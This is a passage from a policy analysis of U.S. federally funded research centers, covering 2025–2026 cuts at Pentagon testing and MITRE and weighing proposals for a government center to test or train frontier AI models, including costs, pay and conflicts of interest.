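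The testing office suffered too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the work stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months. Remaining staff told the auditors they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know well, which raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented problems. Some of the losses were temporary. The office had 45 civilian positions by January 2026, and GAO describes the institute as still supporting it, so at least some work seems to have resumed. But the number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

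#### Was it retaliation?

The claim that the cut was retaliation rests largely on timing. Bertrand reports in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* that in late April 2025 the office put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, on its oversight list. Days later the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, asked for a meeting. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a role in Golden Dome. Hegseth ordered the cut about a month after the office's decision. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said the cut "appears retaliatory". The Pentagon's spokesman said the cut had nothing to do with Golden Dome and was meant to remove redundant work.

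The Pentagon has done little to support its explanation. By May 2026, it had given no justification for the reorganization, according to an August 2026 letter that cites GAO (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The testing office also removed its annual reports from its public website. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), a defense official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is a real concern, but it does not explain why the office removed reports that had been public for years instead of just withholding sensitive details from new ones.

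There are also reasons to doubt that the office was a special target. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that the Pentagon eliminated about 10% of its civilian positions in 2025, and that GAO found the Pentagon had not assessed the effects of those cuts either. The testing office's cut was far deeper, at about three-quarters, but DefenseScoop's *Trump administration shrinks Defense Technical Information Center DTIC staff* (2025) describes a plan to cut the information center, which has no watchdog role, by a similar share, from 154 employees to 40. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the testing office was valuable but "burdensome", and that scaling it back might make some sense.

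Saving money could explain the institute's losses better than it explains the staff cuts. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. Cutting the 96 positions would have saved only $24 million of that, even at $250,000 each, so most of the savings had to come from contracts and test programs.

The best-supported explanation is a change of mission. Hegseth said he wanted the services to "go faster", and in November 2025 he said the department meant to accept more risk in buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). An independent tester is less useful to leaders who have made that choice. Retaliation over Golden Dome is also plausible, but only the people who made the decision know how much it mattered.

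None of these accounts identifies an institute study that angered anyone. The order covered all the office's contractors, including MITRE, so the institute probably lost the work because it worked for that office. This still weakens the argument that long contracts protect candor, because the institute lost an entire line of work in about a week even though it kept its status as an operator and no five-year review found fault with it.

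#### What Congress did

In December 2025 Congress required the defense secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. It also protected seven testing programs from cuts through September 2027, unless the secretary sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* lists the seven programs, and the institute's analysis is not among them. According to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, §139*, the director may hire federally funded centers if the secretary provides the funds. The secretary, who ended the institute's work, therefore still has a large say in whether it continues.

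The Pentagon did not turn against its study centers in general. *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026) reported in July 2026 that RAND's National Defense Research Institute had won a $452.5 million order for research on defense policy and planning. The order shows that the department still wants outside analysis, but it doesn't show whether the department welcomes criticism.

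### MITRE's contracts and layoffs

In April 2025 MITRE announced it would lay off 442 people, a little under 5% of its staff. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025) reports that agencies had canceled 11 of MITRE's contracts since late January. The customers included the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the National Institutes of Health. DOGE claimed the cancellations were worth $28.5 million, although journalists had found many errors in its figures.

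Those 11 contracts probably account for less than half of the layoffs. FFXnow puts MITRE's workforce at 9,400, so its centers' $2.4 billion of federal research spending in 2024 comes to roughly $255,000 per employee. At that rate, 442 jobs would correspond to about $113 million a year, four times the value DOGE claimed. The other layoffs presumably reflect other losses and work that MITRE no longer expected to get. Its chief executive, Mark Peters, said much the same in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025).

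Peters also said that some of the layoffs involved consulting work MITRE had drifted into. He wanted MITRE to return to running its centers and to "hard engineering", and said the cancellations had sped up a change already under way. He had an obvious reason to present the losses as part of a plan, but his account matches what MITRE's commercial critics had long said about mission creep.

This looks like ordinary budget cutting combined with a change of mission at MITRE. Commercial firms lost work at the same time. A procurement official told Nextgov that agencies had cut more than 100 of Deloitte's contracts, worth over $300 million, and about 60 of Booz Allen Hamilton's. There is no sign that agencies were punishing MITRE for its advice, but an official could have used the cuts to get rid of an irritating adviser, and a list of canceled contracts would not show that.

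### A catalog nearly lapses

The same month, MITRE almost had to stop updating the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalog, which gives each publicly known security flaw in software a standard identifier. Security companies and governments use the identifiers to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays for the catalog.

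With funding about to expire, MITRE warned the catalog's board that a break in service could harm security databases and the response to attacks. It told KrebsOnSecurity that it would add no new entries after April 16 (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). The night before, CISA extended the contract for 11 months (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). It then called the program "invaluable".

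Retaliation is unlikely, because the catalog records software flaws, not judgments about CISA's policies. CISA was facing deep cuts to its budget and staff, so budget pressure or disorganization seems more likely. It has not publicly explained why it waited so long.

The program's funding has since become more secure. In January 2026, its board heard that there would be no "funding cliff" in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the impending expiration, and that the program appeared to have a protected line in CISA's budget.

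Security teams around the world depend on the catalog and would have noticed within days if new entries had stopped. Most advice lacks that visibility, and hardly anyone outside the government would know if a sponsor quietly ended a confidential study.

### The plan to break up the atmospheric center

The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado, studies weather and climate. The National Science Foundation sponsors it, and a nonprofit consortium of universities runs it. In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the foundation would break up the center, which he called one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism". He said a comprehensive review was under way and that vital work, such as weather research, would move elsewhere.

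Of the recent cases, this one comes closest to open retaliation for unwelcome findings. Vought objected to what he saw as the message of the center's research, without citing cost or poor management, and he announced the outcome before the review was finished. But the plan would also change the center's mission, since it would keep weather research while breaking up the institution that did it alongside climate research. An administration may decide to fund less climate science without wanting to punish anyone, and it is unclear from Vought's announcement which motive mattered more.

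The announcement also shows that having several sponsors can protect a center only so far. When a sponsor withdraws, other agencies have a chance to take over. That could save a center from one hostile agency, but it helps much less against the White House, because the heads of those agencies work for the same president. Congress is a more independent source of support, since it can direct money to a center that the administration wants to close.

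### The Pentagon reviews its research centers

In January 2026, after a year of cuts, Hegseth ordered a 90-day review of the Defense Department's research organizations, including its own laboratories, federally funded centers and university affiliated centers. In June the Pentagon published the review, which "does not recommend consolidating or eliminating institutions", according to the department's statement in Aerospace America.

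The reviewers identified almost 90 organizations, collected more than 200 data submissions and visited 30 sites, including 30% of the department's federally funded centers, which would be three of the ten. DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* says they made 14 recommendations about infrastructure, workforce and efficiency. The main ones reported were:

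- a protected construction fund for research facilities, with just under $5 billion over five years;
- a higher limit on small construction projects that do not need individual approval from Congress, from $9 million to $20 million;
- a searchable database of specialized and test facilities;
- better communication among the department's laboratories, federally funded centers and university affiliated centers.

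The most important result for the federally funded centers is probably that the review did not call for closing or merging any of them. The construction money would mainly help organizations in government buildings, such as the military's own laboratories, whose facilities are more than 45 years old on average. The database and better communication could help sponsors notice when two centers are doing similar work. None of the reported recommendations would make it harder for an official to cancel a center's tasks after it delivers bad news.

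The review is an example of unwelcome advice. It reported that nearly every one of the military's main laboratories had lost a significant number of employees, about 14% of the workforce overall, partly because of the administration's hiring freeze and resignation program. It described much of the loss as "indiscriminate". A political appointee, Joseph Jewell, led the work for the defense secretary who had carried out those policies, so depending on a superior does not always keep people silent. But the review also requested more money and authority for the department's research, which may have made the criticism easier to deliver. Officials promised an implementation plan, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years* (2026) reported that the plan had no completion date.

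### Can a sponsor pay too much attention?

A sponsor can also weaken a center's independence by supervising it too closely. Officials who approve every step of a project can steer the result without canceling anything. Close supervision of the Energy Department's laboratories has drawn complaints for years, though mostly about delay and cost rather than altered findings.

The three think tanks that criticized the department in 2013 wanted the government to set a laboratory's overall direction, provide the money and let its managers decide how to do the work. They thought the department should still hold laboratories accountable, by restricting one that failed or even dismissing its operator, but should not impose new rules on all the others. This makes sense for an isolated mistake, but is less convincing when a failure exposes a weakness that other laboratories may share, such as poor control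 of classified data.

The department had already begun to change its approach in 2002. Under the older method, which Gallo calls transactional oversight, officials observed, reviewed or approved particular activities. The newer method relies on contractor assurance systems, in which a laboratory monitors its own performance and gives the department the results. For example, a laboratory might track its safety inspections and report recurring problems, so that officials would not have to approve each experiment.

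Many observers considered this an improvement. But in 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises the government on management, urged caution because some laboratories' systems were more developed than others. It wanted the department to verify that each system could identify problems before they occurred.

Assurance systems also raise the problem of candor, because they rely on a laboratory to report its own failures to the agency that can replace its operator. Managers may fear that an honest report will lead the agency to take away the contract or resume the close supervision they disliked. An operator with a secure contract has less to fear from admitting a small mistake, but may also feel less pressure to fix it.

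The close supervision in this dispute seems to have been largely a response to failures in safety, security and contract management. The dispute does not involve retaliation, a budget cut or a change of mission. The failures continued after the department began relying more on the laboratories' own reports, and in 2016 an investigation found that Los Alamos had mishandled hazardous waste. No one can know whether more supervision would have prevented this, or how much useful research the extra approvals delayed. In 2025 GAO still considered contract management a high risk at the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, and wanted better workforce planning and closer monitoring of construction costs and schedules.

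## Who has proposed such a center for advanced AI?

None of the 41 federally funded centers exists mainly to build or test the most capable AI models. Several think tanks and researchers want the government to have an organization that builds or tests them, but most would use a government office, an existing center or a nationalized company. Only the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, seems to have worked through the Federal Acquisition Regulation's conditions for founding a new center.

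The proposals suggest either a center that tests models built by others or a laboratory that trains frontier models only for the government. The regulation does not rule out a third design, a separately run government unit inside a commercial developer, but apparently no one has advocated it.

### How existing centers use AI

Most centers use AI for work they already did. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025) describes how the Institute for Defense Analyses tried language models on long documents, such as the annual defense authorization act, using software designed for sensitive government text. The Software Engineering Institute has expertise in building AI systems, but its mission is to bring new technology to the Defense Department.

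The Energy Department's laboratories do the most AI work. Their main AI program is the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements* describes it as joining the laboratories' data, expertise and scientific instruments into one "engine of discovery". The mission draws on 17 national laboratories, all but one of which are federally funded centers. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects under the $5 billion program, on subjects such as fusion energy and nuclear fuel (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*).

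These projects apply AI to science, and none is meant to produce a rival to the leading commercial models. But the laboratories may soon have much of the hardware needed to build one. ExecutiveGov reports that Argonne National Laboratory plans a computing center on the scale of 100,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, with NVIDIA as its main partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* reports that Meta used 16,000 such chips to train a version of Llama 3.1 and that xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000. The comparison is rough because chips differ in power and Argonne has not yet built its center.

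In November 2025, under a law passed that year, the Department of Energy (2025) also asked for ideas about a public-private consortium that would prepare the laboratories' data and develop "self-improving AI models" for science and engineering. The law requires the department to share those models with the scientific community, so the government would not be their only user.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) proposes expanding the nuclear weapons laboratories' AI work through an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where agents built on frontier models would help with research and security evaluations. The laboratories would need enough computing power to run large numbers of agents, but the plan does not require them to train the underlying models.

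### A center that tests other developers' models

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new center sponsored by the Department of Commerce. The center would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, test American and foreign models for security risks, and help the department with international standards and export controls. Nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan involve Commerce, and the federation doubts that the department has enough experts to carry them out.

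The federation's main reason for choosing an FFRDC is hiring. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. A center could pay more than the civil service and give researchers more freedom to publish than a company usually allows.

The laboratory would work mostly with models that companies had already trained, and might build small ones for experiments. The federation suggests two sizes. The smaller version, a prototype, would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for Commerce. The federation gives no budget for the full version but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

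Setting up a center takes about 18 months. Commerce announced its cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE 17 months later. The federation acknowledges that this is a long time in AI, which is one reason to start with the prototype.

The plan has more trouble with the conditions for founding a center. One condition is that the government has enough expertise to judge the center's work. The federation would rely for this on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that already tests models. CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It would supervise a laboratory with almost nine times its budget while also doing its own testing. The federation wants CAISI to grow, and without that growth this condition looks hard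 to meet in substance.

Commerce would also have to verify that existing sources cannot meet its needs. The federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute focuses on defense, MITRE's center on cybersecurity, and the Energy Department's laboratories on science. Since then, the NSF and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, have announced AI Forge, a joint program with CAISI to make AI more reliable and predictable in national security uses. This overlap weakens the case for a new center but does not eliminate it, because AI Forge is a research program rather than a permanent testing staff.

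#### Using the centers that already exist

The Federation of American Scientists has itself published a more awkward objection. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 memo, federation policy fellow Mingyan Liu argues that existing centers could test frontier models. Liu names four: MITRE's defense center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and the Center for Communications and Computing. The two plans can be reconciled, since Liu's covers classified tests of hacking ability and the earlier one covers measurement and standards more broadly. Still, an official who wanted to block the new laboratory could cite Liu's memo as evidence that the government does not need it.

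Liu wants to change the voluntary testing scheme in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June. Under the order, several agencies write classified benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before selected partners get the model.

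Liu objects that the NSA both helps to write the standards and decides who meets them. Under the proposed change, the Defense Department would order a test from one of its centers whenever a developer volunteered a model. The center would run the tests in an isolated environment and report, for each standard, whether the model was above the threshold, whether it was below it, or whether the results were inconclusive. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which reprints the memo, gives a rough cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

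This would be quicker than founding a new center, because the four already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts. Liu's argument about independence is only partly convincing. AI developers do not fund these centers, so a center would not lose revenue by giving a model a bad report. But the Center for Communications and Computing works mainly for the NSA, so it would be a poor check on that agency's judgment. The testing would also count toward the centers' yearly ceiling, unless intelligence programs paid for it.

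#### Keeping the testers in government

The federation's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* instead proposes expanding CAISI into a much larger government office called "CAISI+". The office would test models for catastrophic risks, do safety research and warn the president directly in an emergency. Its staff would be federal employees, so the federation asks for special hiring powers and competitive pay.

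The table compares the federation's estimates for all of these plans.

| | Who would do the testing | Starting cost | Yearly cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory, small version | A new FFRDC | No estimate | A few tens of millions of dollars | Dozens |
| National AI Laboratory, full version | A new FFRDC | No estimate | About $130 million, if similar to the Software Engineering Institute | About 700, on the same comparison |
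| Liu's plan | Existing defense centers | $30–75 million in the first year | $20–50 million | No estimate |
| CAISI+ | A government office | $155–275 million | $67–155 million | 80–150 technical staff |

CAISI+ would cost a lot for its size because of security. Some tests require a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a foreign government might try to steal them. The office would need only a few hundred advanced chips, but it would keep them in a facility that is cut off from outside networks and can resist the most capable state hackers. The plan for a National AI Laboratory includes money for computing but no such facility. If the laboratory had to hold companies' weights itself, it could cost considerably more than the comparison with the Software Engineering Institute suggests.

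Congress seems to prefer a government office. The House Science Committee approved the *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* in June, a week after members introduced it with bipartisan support. The bill would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would not be an FFRDC despite its name, to measure the risks of AI systems and share information about them (House Science Committee, 2026).

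Others favor government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wanted to keep testing at NIST, but with a clear national security mission. In 2025 it also recommended that the Defense Department build a secure pilot computing cluster to learn how to protect AI models and to develop military applications.

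These groups agree on most of what the testers should do but disagree about who should employ them. That disagreement is mainly about pay and flexibility, the same concerns that led the government to create research centers in the 1940s.

### A government-only laboratory that trains frontier models

MITRE's proposal for "Federal Frontier Labs" is more modest than this second design. In a response to the White House science office, MITRE (2025) proposed partnerships among government, companies and universities. Commercial developers would continue to build the general-purpose models, and the federal laboratories would adapt them to government work and train specialized models on federal data, in fields such as health care, defense and intelligence.

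MITRE did not name an operator for the laboratories, but it would be an obvious candidate. It runs six FFRDCs, and it urged the government to use existing national laboratories and FFRDCs for its wider AI research program. It already does other AI work with Commerce. NIST and MITRE set up two AI research centers in December 2025 with $20 million, according to *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on the blog of the vendor Granted AI. Centers do have access to government data that companies lack, so MITRE's interest does not make the proposal wrong. But it creates a problem for Liu's plan, because a MITRE center that had spent years adapting one company's model would be a doubtful judge of that model's risks.

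Schneier and Sanders (2026) make the most direct call for government laboratories to take over frontier development, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may never be profitable, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors. They propose that the government take over the companies if investors abandon them, and run their research like the national laboratories and their data centers like public utilities. They expect public control to make the models more open and to reduce wasteful competition between training runs.

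They also want to bring the researchers' pay into line with the civil service. This seems inconsistent with their comparison to the national laboratories, most of which use contractors partly to avoid civil service pay. They also describe the new organizations as government agencies, so they may not have an FFRDC in mind.

A milder proposal would leave the companies alone. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) proposes an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions would build and run models that private ones would have to match or beat. It cites Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions, as an example. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) argued for publicly owned AI on security grounds, with the government building everything from chips to applications. Lockwood's *A critique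 of the call for public AI* (2024) argued that the Vanderbilt paper misunderstood the industry and overlooked the Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories as a model.

Other proposals would have the government and companies build frontier models together. An essay in the Hamiltonian Journal argues that the Genesis Mission cannot draw on the companies' ability to scale up AI, and should grow into a national project to build artificial general intelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership of the United States and its allies that might eventually conduct most or all of the largest training runs. The partnership would get the best chips first, and private developers could join it or build on its models. Its main attraction is control over the riskiest training, but it could also reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps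 four to one.

Opponents think a public developer would fail. When the columnist Ezra Klein suggested a public option, the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) replied that officials could not keep up with technology companies. The article, also published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov and predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that public ownership would also let officials decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Thierer's objection applies to both ordinary agencies and contractor-run laboratories, but the Healthcare.gov comparison is weaker against the laboratories, since some, such as Los Alamos,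 have built very complex things.

None of these plans is for a laboratory that trains frontier models solely for the government. Schneier and Sanders want models for the public, and the allied partnership would let companies build on its work. A government-only laboratory is therefore partly hypothetical. An agency might want one if it needed a model trained on secret data or did not trust a company to keep supplying models, though it might not be able to pay for one.

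### A government unit inside a commercial developer

The third design is hypothetical. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would keep its commercial business and set up a separate unit, with its own managers and secure computers, to develop models for one government sponsor. The closest published argument, in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), is that national security requires a "classified AI development track", much as it once required classified networks. The paper does not propose placing that track inside a developer.

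Several proposals would place outsiders inside AI companies to evaluate their work, whereas the government unit would build models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators in frontier laboratories. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanently stationing examiners there to check the companies' safeguards, and compares them to the Pentagon staff who oversee work in weapons factories.

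The regulation would allow such a unit, since a center can be an identifiably separate part of a larger organization. Leidos already runs the government's cancer laboratory this way. The sponsor would almost certainly have to be a civilian agency such as Energy or Commerce, because the Defense Department accepts only nonprofit operators and Congress bars it from founding new centers.

This approach would appeal to a sponsor because the center could start with a working model and experienced engineers rather than spend years assembling both. The developer could also keep selling to everyone else. The Army Air Forces made a similar choice in 1946 by placing Project RAND inside Douglas Aircraft, but the arrangement troubled both Douglas and its rivals, and RAND became independent in 1948.

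## Could a frontier AI developer live on these terms?

A leading AI company could not put its whole business under the rules for federally funded centers without losing most of its income. A separate unit of a company, a new laboratory or a testing center might be able to operate under them, but each would have trouble with different rules.

### Could the government afford one?

OpenAI alone spends far more than the government spends on all 41 centers. Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its costs were about $20.9 billion in three months. At that rate, OpenAI would spend the yearly budget of Sandia National Laboratories, the largest center, in about 20 days.

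Anthropic's costs are lower but rising fast. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which implies costs of about $17 billion. More than half of that was for computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about as much as in the previous two quarters combined.

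| | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research spending at all 41 centers | Fiscal year 2024 | Just over $31 billion |
| Federal research spending at Sandia | Fiscal year 2024 | $4.6 billion |
| OpenAI's costs, before stock awards | Third quarter of 2026 | $20.9 billion |
| Anthropic's operating costs | First half of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |

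Customers and investors pay these bills. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, and the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November stock offering, according to Landymore (2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). A center that worked only for the government would have no shares to sell and few other customers, so it would depend on Congress for nearly all its money.

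A government-only laboratory would not need all this money, because a developer presumably uses much of its computing to run models for customers. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that creating an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which a large center could afford. But that estimate seems to cover only a single model, and a laboratory trying to stay at the frontier would also have to pay for experiments, failed training runs and a successor soon afterward.

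If it needed a quarter of the computing that Anthropic used in the first half of 2026, and 1,000 staff who cost $450,000 each (roughly Anthropic's average without stock), it would spend about $4.5 billion a year on computing and $450 million on staff. The total, about $5 billion, is slightly more than Sandia spends. The quarter is a guess. The total would be about $2.2 billion with a tenth of Anthropic's computing, and about $9.4 billion with half.

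Congress could find $5 billion, which is less than 3% of the research and development that the government finances. The 2026 defense appropriations act set aside a third of that $5 billion for cost increases on ships from earlier years. Congress would find it harder to make long commitments. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That equals about 26 years of federal research spending at all the centers. An agency that gets its money a year at a time and can cancel a center's tasks within a week would be a much less attractive customer for a company building data centers.

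### What would a developer give up?

The competition ban covers only bids for federal work, so a company bound by it could still sell a chatbot to the public. The conflict-of-interest rules and the Defense Department's ban on commercial work would hurt the company's business much more.

If a sponsor applied all these terms to a whole company, OpenAI would have to give up most of its $50 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic would lose most of about $68 billion a year, at its third-quarter rate. To replace either sum, the sponsor would have to spend more than the government now spends on all the centers combined. Softer terms that let the company keep its commercial business would be hard to reconcile with past practice. In the 1990s the Defense Department would not let MITRE keep even 11% of its business in an affiliate.

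If the terms bound only a separate unit, a developer would give up very little, because the rest of the company could still sell to agencies, businesses and the public.

### Sandia and its corporate operators

Companies have run Sandia, a laboratory that engineers nuclear weapons, in roughly this way since 1949, when President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take it over. AT&T ran the laboratory through a new subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, without a fee or profit until 1993. Martin Marietta, a defense manufacturer that soon became part of Lockheed Martin, then took over. Honeywell has operated Sandia through a subsidiary since 2017.

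AT&T's management of Sandia is the best evidence that a large commercial company can run a secret laboratory for decades without giving up its own business. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. AT&T was a regulated monopoly with a secure income, so it could afford to work for nothing. Its customers wanted telephones, and only the government could buy what Sandia designed, so Sandia's engineers had few chances to favor AT&T's products.

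Lockheed Martin's business was closer to Sandia's work. It built the Trident missiles that carry warheads containing Sandia-designed components, so the laboratory's work and its parent's products had to fit together. The best-known dispute from that period concerned the contract rather than the weapons. In 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay about $4.8 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had used federal money to lobby for its contract to be extended without competition.

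An AI unit would be much closer to its parent's business than either of these. It would build the same kind of product with the same methods, probably starting from the same model. If its researchers used government money to find a better way to train models, the parent would want to use that method in its next commercial release, and an auditor would struggle to establish where the idea had come from. Project RAND caused similar suspicions at Douglas Aircraft, though their work overlapped much less because RAND wrote studies and Douglas built planes.

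Anthropic's legal form might make it easier for the company to accept running a unit without a fee. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, so they could probably agree to run a unit at cost, as AT&T did, without outside investors' support. The Defense Department would still not accept the company as an operator, because a public benefit corporation is not a nonprofit.

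### Could a developer judge its rivals' models?

A developer's unit could hardly test other companies' models, because its parent would gain whenever a rival did badly. At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running about 20% below the company's expectations, which implies a shortfall of about $12.5 billion a year. Forlini cites reporting that attributes the shortfall partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. If early testers' complaints can contribute to a gap that large, an official finding that a model was unsafe could be worth billions to the few companies its customers might switch to.

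All three kinds of organizational conflict would arise at once. Engineers would tend to write tests for the risks they had already dealt with in their own model. They would also see rivals' unreleased models, and even with a firewall, they would still remember any clever techniques when they went back to work for the parent. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have good reason to refuse the other such access.

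Business ties between the companies complicate this. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. If a unit of Anthropic tested a Google model, it would have a reason to be harsh because Google is a competitor and a reason to be lenient because Google is one of Anthropic's main sales channels. An outsider could not tell which had affected the result.

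A developer's unit could not solve this by declining tasks that involved a conflict of interest. The most capable models come from its parent or its parent's rivals, so the unit would have to decline nearly every important test.

A government-only laboratory would have a milder version of the problem. It would have nothing to sell, but it would have to justify its budget, and a report that commercial models were unsafe would help it do so. It would be better for a different center to do the testing.

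### A ceiling on the wrong cost

In 2021 Congress limited the Defense Department's ten centers to a combined 6,053 staff years, and the centers cost the department $2.6 billion that year. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so its entire workforce would have fit under that limit while the company spent $17 billion in six months.

The 2026 ceiling is in dollars, but it covers only costs related to technical staff. If an existing defense center housed the $5 billion laboratory, about $450 million, or roughly a tenth of the laboratory's budget, would count toward the limit of $2,886.3 million. The $4.5 billion of computing probably would not. The ceiling would affect the other nine centers more, because the laboratory's staff would use about 16% of the allowance they all share.

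AI agents would weaken the ceiling further. If the laboratory replaced half its programmers with agents, its staff costs would fall and its computing bill would rise. It would then use less of its ceiling even if it did twice as much work. The old limit counted paid hours, so it would also have missed the agents' work, since agents aren't paid by the hour. The department could try to count computing as a staff-related cost when agents do staff work, but it is unclear whether the act allows this.

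A cap on total spending, like the one in the Senate committee's 2022 draft, would solve most of this. Congress could also limit computing directly. Compliance should be easier to check than most things a center does, because a data center has to track its chips and electricity anyway.

### Can a center pay enough?

The government reimburses contractors for up to $671,000 a year per employee, at the 2025 rate. Whether that is enough for AI researchers depends mainly on their stock compensation. Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per worker each month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That is nearly $1.3 million a year per worker, almost twice the cap. But *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports from the company's filing that $1.1 billion of the total was stock. The remaining salaries, bonuses,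 benefits and payroll taxes average about $450,000 a year per employee.

So a center could match Anthropic's average pay in cash, though not what the most sought-after researchers earn. It could not match the stock awards, because a nonprofit has no stock to give and federal cost rules have long barred reimbursement for pay that depends on changes in a company's share price. OpenAI's stock awards cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The Defense Department committed about as much to its ten centers in all of fiscal year 2021.

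Employees' accumulated wealth is larger still. At the offering price, the shares behind Anthropic employees' options and stock units were worth about $43.9 million per worker, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Someone paid the full $671,000 would need 65 years to earn that. The average overstates what a typical employee has, because it ignores the price of exercising the options and because early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones.

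Researchers want more than money. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many top industry researchers have looked for university posts, despite much lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. Anthropic warned investors that many of its employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they thought the company was failing to live up to it. Researchers who already have several million dollars may also not care much about their next salary.

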